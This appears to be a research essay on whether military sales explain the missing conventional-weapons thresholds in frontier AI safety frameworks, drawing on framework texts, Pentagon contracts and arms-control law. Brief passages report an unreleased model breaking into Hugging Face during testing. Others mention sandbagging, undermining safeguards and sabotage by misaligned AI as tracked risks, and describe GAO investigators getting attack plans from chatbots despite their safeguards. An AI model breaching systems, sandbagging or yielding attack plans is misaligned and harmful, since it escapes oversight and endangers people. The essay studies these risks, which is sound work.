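# Whether commercial incentives explain missing conventional-weapons thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

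## What the frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic (2026) dates the first edition of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 19, 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next eight months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, covers twelve developers.

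Frontier safety frameworks often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They rarely mention conventional weapons, such as explosives, drones and missiles, and no developer appears to test its models against a threshold for them. Several of the same developers sell to armed forces, so readers may suspect that the sales explain the gap. Assessing that explanation requires a more exact description of the gap than is usually given, because one developer does name weapons development in its framework, and several have no working threshold for nuclear weapons either.

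### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives enough detail to follow one threshold from beginning to end.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who could do what harm with a model's help and by what route. For biological and chemical weapons, it has two levels. At the lower one, called High, OpenAI worries that non-state groups will carry out more attacks with existing agents. A model therefore reaches High when it meaningfully helps "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. The field calls this difference uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person, group or state could do without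 it.

OpenAI's evaluators then question the model on five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. They also check whether it can use outside tools, such as to order precursor materials online. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined adversary could get out of it. OpenAI runs automated tests first, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results are unclear, it can add what it calls deep dives, such as expert red-teaming or wet-lab studies. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which judges all the evidence and is not bound by the scores.

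If OpenAI's advisory group finds that a model has crossed the lower threshold, OpenAI has to secure the model and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and show that the refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, monitor use closely enough to catch malicious users in time, or limit access to people it trusts. The advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The higher level, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

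OpenAI has since applied a Critical threshold in another domain, cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, it announced in a post, *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold.

A developer can still serve some customers after a model crosses a threshold, because access for trusted users counts as a safeguard. Anthropic also lets some trusted users past the filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests. A threshold for conventional weapons would therefore not automatically exclude a defense ministry, but the developer would have to justify giving it access. A developer can also test for a threshold indirectly. OpenAI prioritizes its biological tests and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons as well. A working threshold here therefore means one against which the developer actually assesses its models, even if the test is indirect.

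### Framework, usage policy and contract

A developer has three tools for restricting military work. Its frontier safety framework calls for safeguards based on what a model can do, whoever the customer is. Its usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with a model, however capable the model is. A ban on designing weapons, for example, would apply to users of weak and powerful models alike. A contractual use limit is a term in an agreement with a single customer. For example, a clause could forbid an armed force to let the model direct autonomous weapons.

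Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves "other concerns" to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it now addresses that risk through its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

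So the absence of a risk from a framework is poor evidence that the developer ignores it. But a usage policy rule is no substitute for a framework threshold, because a developer can write the rule without testing the model and relax it for one customer without learning anything new about what the model can do. Anthropic's framework and usage policy are connected at one point, because its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. A working weapons threshold would presumably be part of that review.

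### The risk domains, developer by developer

Developers revise these frameworks often, so a claim about them can be out of date within months. Google DeepMind's current text appears to be version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest version on the company's list in July 2026. Meta renamed its framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in the second version, which it announced together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model.

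The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework still appears to be in force. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Astra had come close to the Critical cyber level, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, most of the framework dated from December 2023, and OpenAI thought it no longer fit the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still classified Astra under the existing framework. It does not seem to have published a rewritten version by November 18, when it described its newer practices, such as safety cases and wider monitoring, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

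| Developer | Framework, version, date | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D in key domains, assessed for AI R&D only |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, April 17, 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D and misalignment |
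| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2, 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, on METR's list | Capabilities that would pose severe risk (METR's general description) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, on METR's list | As for xAI |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, on METR's list | As for xAI |

The last three rows rely on METR's list, which shows that xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have frameworks but not what each framework leaves out. Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 were current when the list was made, so it dates from between September 2025 and February 2026. Establishing that no developer has a conventional-weapons threshold would require checking those three companies' frameworks and those of the smaller companies on the list.

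The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover three domains: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behavior. The consensus does not include conventional weapons.

The four detailed rows do not closely match that consensus. Only Google DeepMind lists all four types of CBRN weapon. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework is for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or radiological weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop CBRN weapons, but since the February 2026 rewrite its weapons thresholds have specified only chemical and biological agents. Meta's three areas also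 leave out nuclear weapons, and OpenAI keeps them in a waiting category.

If three of these four developers have no working threshold even for nuclear weapons, the gap is not limited to the weapons that armed forces buy in bulk. An explanation for the missing conventional thresholds should either account for the missing nuclear ones too or give a reason for treating the two differently.

### OpenAI's five criteria

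OpenAI is unusually explicit about how a risk earns a threshold. It treats an ability as a "Tracked Category" if the risk meets five criteria, which it drew up partly under the influence of Meta's earlier framework:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
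- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using only the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm arrives at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A risk has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". OpenAI measures them at each deployment the framework covers, and crossing a threshold has the consequences described above.

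OpenAI's "Research Categories" cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for these abilities, and to provide summaries of its findings where feasible. The five categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None has its own High and Critical levels, though OpenAI lists a possible response for each.

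Nuclear weapons show how a very grave risk can end up there. OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified and that fissile material is hard to obtain, and it concludes that nobody can study the matter fully outside a classified setting. It does not say which criterion fails, but "measurable" is the natural reading. Persuasion went the other way, out of the framework altogether, because OpenAI judged that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. (Google DeepMind's current framework does include harmful manipulation, so the developers do not all draw this line in the same place.)

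Conventional weapons are on neither of OpenAI's lists. OpenAI has marked nuclear weapons for further study but not conventional ones, and it gives no reason in the framework for leaving conventional weapons out. In its passage on nuclear risks, OpenAI says it builds safeguards against high-risk requests about building weapons and tests how well its models refuse them. A model can therefore refuse to help with a weapon even if the framework has no threshold for it.

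### Anthropic's weapons-development row

Anthropic's framework appears to cover conventional weapons, though only within a broader threshold. The fourth row of its table of thresholds concerns AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself. It does not define "weapons development" there, but chemical and biological weapons have their own rows, so the phrase presumably extends to other weapons, both nuclear and conventional.

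Directly after this, Anthropic says its evaluations will look only at AI R&D "for now", and gives three reasons. AI research probably plays to the current strengths of AI systems, it is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains", and faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. Tractability bears most directly on whether a weapons test is possible, and the discussion of measurement difficulty covers whether that reason holds up.

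Under the narrower definition, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Missile design fits the description at the head of the row, but a model that transformed it and did little for AI research would meet neither test, so weapons development has no working threshold.

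The wording almost certainly dates from February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that day, already has the same four examples and the same remark about tractability. Anthropic's changelog describes 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, and no earlier entry records a threshold for weapons development in general. Anthropic came closest in October 2024, when it added a threshold for AI R&D and said that this threshold might serve as an early warning of automated research in other domains.

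Anthropic has issued four revisions since then. In two of them, 3.1 and 3.4, it reworked the test for AI R&D in this row but left the limit on evaluation unchanged.

The row on weapons development also binds Anthropic less tightly than a tracked category would bind OpenAI, so it was an easier step to take. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. It does promise to discuss in regular risk reports whether its models have crossed the thresholds.

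### Three thresholds that could be missing

People who say that the frameworks lack a conventional-weapons threshold could have any of three things in mind.

The most familiar kind of conventional-weapons threshold would concern help to small groups with explosives or drones. Much like OpenAI's biological threshold, it would measure how much more people with modest training can do when given the model. It would guard against terrorists and criminals, not defense customers, and a developer can exempt trusted users, so it need not lose the developer much military business. A separate difficulty is that such attacks may not reach the scale the frameworks require.

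A threshold for helping states develop weapons would depend on whether a model speeds up the work of a national laboratory or an arms manufacturer. Anthropic's fourth row is a threshold of this kind. Developers do not object in general to thresholds that involve states. Anthropic had one for state CBRN programs in 2025, and Meta considers both state and non-state actors in its threat scenarios. Conventional arms are awkward because the state may be the paying customer. Anthropic recommends that once AI reaches the threshold in the fourth row, a developer should show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A company that sold models for weapons design would have to reconcile its sales with that standard, though it could argue that arming a lawful government is not a catastrophe.

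The remaining possibility is a threshold for models' ability to run weapons autonomously, that is, to find and attack targets without a person directing each step. The danger here comes from the model's own actions rather than from help it gives a human weapon-maker. Two existing provisions come close to covering this. OpenAI's research category of long-range autonomy covers models that could carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of undirected actions. Anthropic's row on misaligned systems covers sabotage by AI that people rely on heavily, and the company expects that it may one day apply to systems deployed within government. Neither provision would cover a weapon that did exactly what its operator wanted, but a contractual use limit can address such a weapon directly.

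### What an explanation would have to show

Defense business explains a missing threshold if the developer would have adopted one, or been much more likely to, without military revenue or the hope of it. Showing that a company had a motive is not enough, because it might have left the threshold out anyway. Its staff might have seen no way to test for it, regarded arms as the government's responsibility, or been thinking about pandemics instead.

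We also need to explain both why the early frameworks, written in 2023 and 2024, did not include conventional weapons and why no company has added a threshold for them since. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times and Google DeepMind three times, and each revision was a chance to add a threshold and test for it. The reasons for the original omission and the continued one may differ. A company might have overlooked conventional weapons at first because it was worried about engineered viruses, and might still leave them out because a threshold would now be awkward for an important customer. Later contracts could explain the continued omission but not the original one, unless the company was already hoping for them when it wrote the first version.

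Anthropic's fourth row makes the second question harder to answer. In February 2026 the company added weapons development to its table and, in the same row, declined to test for it. A company that wanted to hide the subject could have left it out, so a commercial explanation has to account for both the mention and the missing test. One possible explanation is that the mention does little commercial harm as long as it doesn't lead to an evaluation.

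## The case for commercial incentives

A company that sells AI models to armed forces has little to gain from measuring how much those models help with weapons, and it may well prefer not to run the tests. If the tests find no uplift, the company has spent money to learn that its product is less useful than the customer hoped. If they find a lot of uplift, the company has to add safeguards, explain itself in public, or both.

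That preference could keep a conventional-weapons threshold out of a framework in four ways. The threshold could restrict a product the company already sells. Developers write their own lists of risks, so they can leave out an ability that a customer pays for. A published finding of military uplift could lead to regulation or export controls. And a company may not want to offend a government that can punish it. The last two concerns could influence even a developer with no defense sales.

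### Restricting a product on sale

Suppose a developer adopted a threshold for helping states design weapons, built like OpenAI's threshold for biology. It would test each new model, and sooner or later one would reach the threshold. The developer would then have to apply the same kinds of safeguards: refusals, monitoring or restricted access.

A military customer could object to all of these safeguards. It wants answers to questions about weapons, so it would see a refusal as a defect. It is unlikely to want a company's staff reading its queries, especially on a classified network. Restricted access would hurt it least, but the developer would have to defend giving the customer an ability the developer had just classified as dangerous. If the framework also had a higher level that required a halt, as OpenAI's does, the customer might not get the next model at all.

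There is some evidence that the Pentagon wants AI models that rarely refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the story, got the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed contract contains the phrase. OpenAI says the department proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

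Even by OpenAI's account, the customer asked for fewer refusals. A working weapons threshold would have pushed the company to refuse more often or to write an exception. But if that account is right, a developer can turn down such a request and keep the contract, so the commercial pressure seems weaker than it would from the request alone.

Usage policies constrain companies less than thresholds do. *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* describes companies' public accounts of the military uses they allow as "vague by design". Shoker draws on experience as a researcher whom colleagues often asked for feedback on such policies. A company with a vague rule can settle what it means with each customer. A threshold leaves less room for this because the company has to state what it will measure and then abide by the result.

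Lost military sales are a good explanation for the absence of thresholds on helping states develop weapons and on models that run weapons autonomously, but a poor one for the absence of a threshold on helping novices with explosives or drones, because that threshold would cost the developer little military business. If lost sales were the only reason, we might expect the frameworks to include the novice threshold and omit only the other two.

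### Writing one's own list of risks

A developer can usually leave a risk out of its framework without anyone's permission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, many of the measures in the frameworks are voluntary. Companies can also choose to depart from the common focus on catastrophic risks. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophe.

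An omission is also hard for outsiders to see. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it had to say so, and readers could judge its reasons. It has never had to explain leaving out conventional weapons, because it never listed them.

This freedom might matter more for conventional weapons than for other risks. Armed forces pay for help with conventional military work, but no legitimate customer pays for help with a nerve agent, so a developer can list chemical weapons without losing sales. However, armed forces also pay for cyber capabilities, and OpenAI keeps a cyber threshold even though it describes cyber defense as a vital part of its national security business.

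Freedom to choose the list explains how a commercial motive, if there was one, could have shaped a framework without anyone having to defend the decision, but that freedom is not itself a motive.

### Mind the Gap

The best-known critics of the frameworks' priorities are Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry. They wrote the first of their two papers on the subject with Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation.

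*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that debate about foundation models (general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT) has concentrated on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons and crowded out discussion of ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). The paper calls ISTAR more urgent because armed forces already use AI for it. Its main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel has used in Gaza. These systems are not foundation models, but the paper treats them as a precedent. It also cites Primer Technologies, a defense contractor that advertises a system for automatically generating targeting reports from public sources.

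They argue that limits on computing power, or on releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), do not address the military risk of training commercial models on personal data. Developers train these models on large amounts of it, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. The same data can help an armed force decide whom to watch or attack. No known method reliably stops a trained model from exposing it, and an adversary can extract some of it just by querying the model.

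They give the example of the US executive order of October 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Almost no model at the time exceeded these thresholds, so the reporting rules did not cover the military uses that already existed. They want governments to consider removing personal data from training sets and separating military models from commercial ones.

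This gap overlaps with the one in the frameworks but is different. Khlaaf and colleagues write mainly about government policy, and about finding and choosing targets rather than designing or building weapons. A developer could adopt a threshold for missile design without addressing their complaint.

Khlaaf and her co-authors suggest that ISTAR may have been left out to weaken regulation, or because people simply failed to consider a wider class of uses. They don't choose between these explanations, and they don't blame revenue. They observe that commercial labs are working with armed forces to adapt models to military data, but they don't say that this work caused the neglect. In an interview about the paper for Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Khlaaf said that some companies were pitching models to the military that they had trained on commercial data.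 She argued that such models are unsuitable, but did not say that the companies had kept quiet about targeting in order to sell them.

### Safety Co-Option

The second paper comes closer to the commercial explanation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable, starting from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found formal risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide whether to accept it.

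Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers now set their own safety standards because no government has settled how much risk from AI is tolerable. They object that, in frontier safety frameworks, a company may promise its models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining or quantifying the term. They also object to Google DeepMind's use of the phrase "safety case". In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system meets a limit someone has already set, but they say DeepMind uses it to help set the limit.

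As a result, they write, "those with self-interest in the development and deployment of AI-based systems" determine the risk tolerances. They also mention the industry's lobbying power. This strongly supports the claim that developers write their own rules and have a stake in the outcome.

The paper does not claim that military revenue kept conventional weapons off the list. These passages do not specify what the self-interest consists of, and it could include market share or prestige as easily as defense contracts. The paper says that developers weaken safety principles "purposely or inadvertently", which leaves open whether they intend to. The pressure it describes most often is the supposed race with China, which developers and officials use to justify adopting AI quickly.

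They also use "threshold" to mean a limit on the harm that society will accept from a system in use, such as a maximum failure rate for a targeting tool, rather than a level of model ability. An armed force could buy a targeting system that met the strictest reliability standard even if the framework of the company that built it had no threshold for conventional weapons.

Other writers make related complaints. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* finds a "significant conflict of interest" in the fact that only the AI providers know how military systems performed in evaluations. Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* accuses the technology industry, government and academia of discussing AI ethics at length while leaving out AI's use in weapons. Like the two papers, these passages point to a neglected subject or a company with an interest in it. Neither observation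 is enough to show that military money kept a threshold out of the frameworks.

### Inviting regulation

A threshold produces findings that a government can act on. The United States already controls exports of weapons and of many civilian goods with military uses. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that these controls extend to information and data, and that the list of controlled munitions may already cover military data used in some AI weapons. They want the controls broadened.

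Suppose a developer announces that its newest model gives engineers substantial help with missile guidance. Officials could reasonably ask whether the law should keep foreigners from getting the model or its outputs. The developer might then need a license to serve customers abroad, or have to withdraw the model from some countries. The announcement would put its ordinary business at risk, which for most developers is worth far more than military sales, and the developer could avoid having to make it by never testing the model for this ability.

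Events in 2026 made this fear more realistic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the White House set out to free AI from government constraints but then prepared to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. It changed its mind because a group of models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, could find security flaws in software very quickly. On June 2, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), whether the order covers a model depends on its score on a classified test of cyber capability.

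The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out turning it into a licensing system. But *Thinking Outside the Box*, a newsletter article from AI Central, reports that the Commerce Department used its export control authority in June to suspend worldwide access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If that is accurate, the government temporarily cut a company off from its whole market because of what its models could do, without a new law.

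All of this concerned cyber capability, however, and the developers still tested for it and published their findings. They evidently accepted that regulatory risk, so the commercial explanation works only if they had a reason to be more cautious about weapons. One possible reason is that export law has covered arms for much longer than cyber capability, and more strictly. Another is that the companies can sell cyber capability to all kinds of defenders, which gives them an incentive to advertise it.

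Keeping quiet also protects a company only until someone else runs the tests. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed attack plans despite the models' safeguards. A developer with its own threshold could at least have answered such a report with its own measurements.

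### Offending the government

The American government buys from AI developers, regulates them, and can discourage other companies from dealing with them. For example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 in a dispute over two limits on military use, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026).

From then on, a developer thinking about a conventional-weapons threshold had to consider that officials might see it as a technical safety measure, or as a private company reserving the right to decide which weapons work the armed forces could do with its product. A cautious executive could decide to avoid the question even if no official had asked them to.

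Sharing models under the June order is voluntary, but many people in the industry also fear that declining would hurt their standing with the administration, according to the reporter Diego Munhoz in KANW's *Trump's AI review order raises questions about federal oversight* (2026).

Neither case involved a capability threshold. Anthropic's dispute was about contractual use limits. A threshold that exempted the American armed forces would not restrict them, and the Pentagon might welcome it, since testing against it would show what an adversary could do with the same model. Fear of punishment therefore better explains why frameworks lack a threshold that applies to everyone than why they lack one with a government exemption.

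### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office said the contracts were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of advanced AI (CDAO, 2025).

Much more detail came out in September 2026, when the Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract records. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The prototypes later became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon runs on its classified networks.

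All four agreements provide for information sharing, in which the companies learn about military needs and the Pentagon learns about the companies' technology. The agreements also provide for risk forecasting and for tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario instead of acting it out.

The most detailed terms on engineers in the records come from a later document, an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated February 27, 2026. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. Biddle quotes Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who says the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and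 killing. However, the clause appears only in OpenAI's amendment, and the Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The clause also doesn't show what the July 2025 agreements provided.

These records strengthen the argument about restricting a product. The companies had agreed to develop tools for military advantage, not just to sell the Pentagon the chatbot that everyone else uses, and a threshold on military capability could apply to those tools. Khlaaf also says in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the four contracts allowed.

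The information-sharing terms let a company discuss military risks with the Pentagon in private, so it has less need to publish a threshold and may have less wish to. But the terms also suggest that the companies did not ignore military risks altogether, and that they may have regarded the government as the right place to take them. Nothing Biddle reports from the records shows the Pentagon asking a developer to leave a risk out of its framework. Such a request could be hidden, though, because the government blacked out large parts of the records, including an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment.

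### How much money was at stake

Each company could earn up to $200 million, but the Pentagon did not promise to pay that much. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies compete for task orders, the individual pieces of work for which the department pays. OpenAI's agreement runs for two years, so the company would receive an average of $100 million a year if it earned the full amount.

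OpenAI put its annualized revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) at about $10 billion in June 2025, so the contract could increase that by up to about 1 percent. Anthropic reported more than $5 billion that August, so the same $100 million would come to less than 2 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $96 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or some $385 billion at an annual rate, so the contract was worth about 0.03 percent of its revenue. xAI was a much smaller business, so the money could have mattered more there.

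Dividing the full $200 million by a single year's revenue would double the shares. The shares also shrink as a company's revenue grows. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $100 million is 0.2 percent.

A company would be unlikely to redesign its safety policy for 1 percent of its revenue, particularly if the change upset its staff or other customers. Until recently, many start-ups had reason to avoid the Pentagon. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites a national commission on AI, which found the Pentagon so slow and bureaucratic that even trying to work with it was economically irrational for many start-ups.

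Defenders of the commercial explanation can reply that the July contracts were only an entry into a larger market. The Pentagon's budget is close to a trillion dollars a year. If AI companies eventually won 1 percent of it, they would share nearly $10 billion a year, a hundred times the yearly average under one of the July ceilings. The business has already grown beyond the first four contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight companies with which the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren complains that the department has given virtually no details of the terms. The department has not published what the agreements are worth.

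Several of those companies also sell cloud computing. A department that adopts a company's model may rent servers from the same company to run it, store its data there, and find it expensive to leave. Google described its July award as a contract for both AI and cloud capabilities. In such a deal, the company could charge less for the model than for the cloud services, although the amount for the cloud services is not public.

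Political favor may be worth more than either. If the government can suspend a model worldwide, as AI Central reports, all the revenue from that model depends partly on good relations with Washington. Companies appear to work at those relations. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that after the security incidents of summer 2026 the technology giants pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

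This reply answers the objection that $200 million is too little to matter, but it makes the explanation harder to test. The value of future contracts and political favor has no fixed limit, so almost any large American developer has a reason to want them, whatever it sells to the military today. A motive that nearly every company shares cannot explain why one put weapons development in its framework and the others did not. If this motive explains the missing thresholds, they should also be missing whether a company has a large defense contract, a small one or none, unless the companies with the most to lose behave differently.

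## The case for government authority over conventional arms

Armed forces lawfully own missiles, drones and artillery, and in a democracy elected officials decide which ones to buy. This gives a developer a reason unrelated to revenue for leaving conventional weapons out of its framework. If it listed help with missile design as a danger, it would be judging work that its own government orders, funds and supervises, without having been elected to do so. On this view, a framework should cover weapons that nobody may lawfully make, such as nerve agents, and leave the rest to the state.

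The Trump administration holds a strong version of this view. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets AI policy for the military and intelligence agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes the order more narrowly, as applying to companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. On either reading, the order targets companies that restrict use, and a developer can adopt a capability threshold without restricting how the military uses its models.

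### Banned weapons and permitted ones

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except for peaceful purposes, such as vaccine research. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons in much the same way and adds inspections. Its parties also promise not to help anyone make such weapons and to pass criminal laws that bind people and companies on their territory. Nearly every state has joined both treaties. A developer that sets a threshold for nerve agents is therefore applying a judgment that almost every government has already made.

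Under the law on conventional arms, by contrast, states may hold a weapon unless a rule forbids it. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defense, and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales, recognizes that states have a legitimate interest in acquiring conventional arms. General rules of war forbid weapons that nobody can aim at a military target and weapons that cause needless suffering. Separate treaties ban particular types, including anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, but they bind only the states that join. The United States has not joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. In 2025, five European states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban.

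Those withdrawals support the case for government authority. Governments revise which arms they consider acceptable as threats change, and they answer to voters for those decisions, which a company would not do for its list of intolerable capabilities.

Most of the law also depends on who uses a weapon and how. The same guidance software can send a missile into an airbase or a hospital. A frontier safety framework measures what a model can do, so it is a clumsy way to separate lawful users from unlawful ones. A usage policy or a contract can do that more directly.

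This argument applies only to states, however. A private person has no right to build a truck bomb, so a developer that guards against one is not overruling any government. The GAO's tests of public chatbots concerned this sort of user. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, two of the four chatbots suggested a vehicle bomb and two suggested a drone attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect. Respect for government authority might explain why a developer has no threshold for helping an arms ministry, but not why no developer has one for helping novices with explosives.

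### How states review their own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Each state does its own reviews and need not publish them.

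An Article 36 review would provide little information about uplift. If a model helps an engineer design a fuse, the lawyers assess whether armed forces may use the fuse, not how much the model contributed or who else could get the same help. A targeting aid built on a general-purpose model comes closer to what Article 36 covers, because the article extends to any new "means or method of warfare".

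The Pentagon has a more specific rule, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. It issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve many of them before formal development and again before fielding. The directive is the closest American policy comes to the missing threshold for models that run weapons autonomously.

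The directive may not restrain the department much. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post whose anonymous authors consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the government itself calls the term flexible. The authors know of no statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it. The June 2026 memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September, to do so and required it to review the text every year after that.

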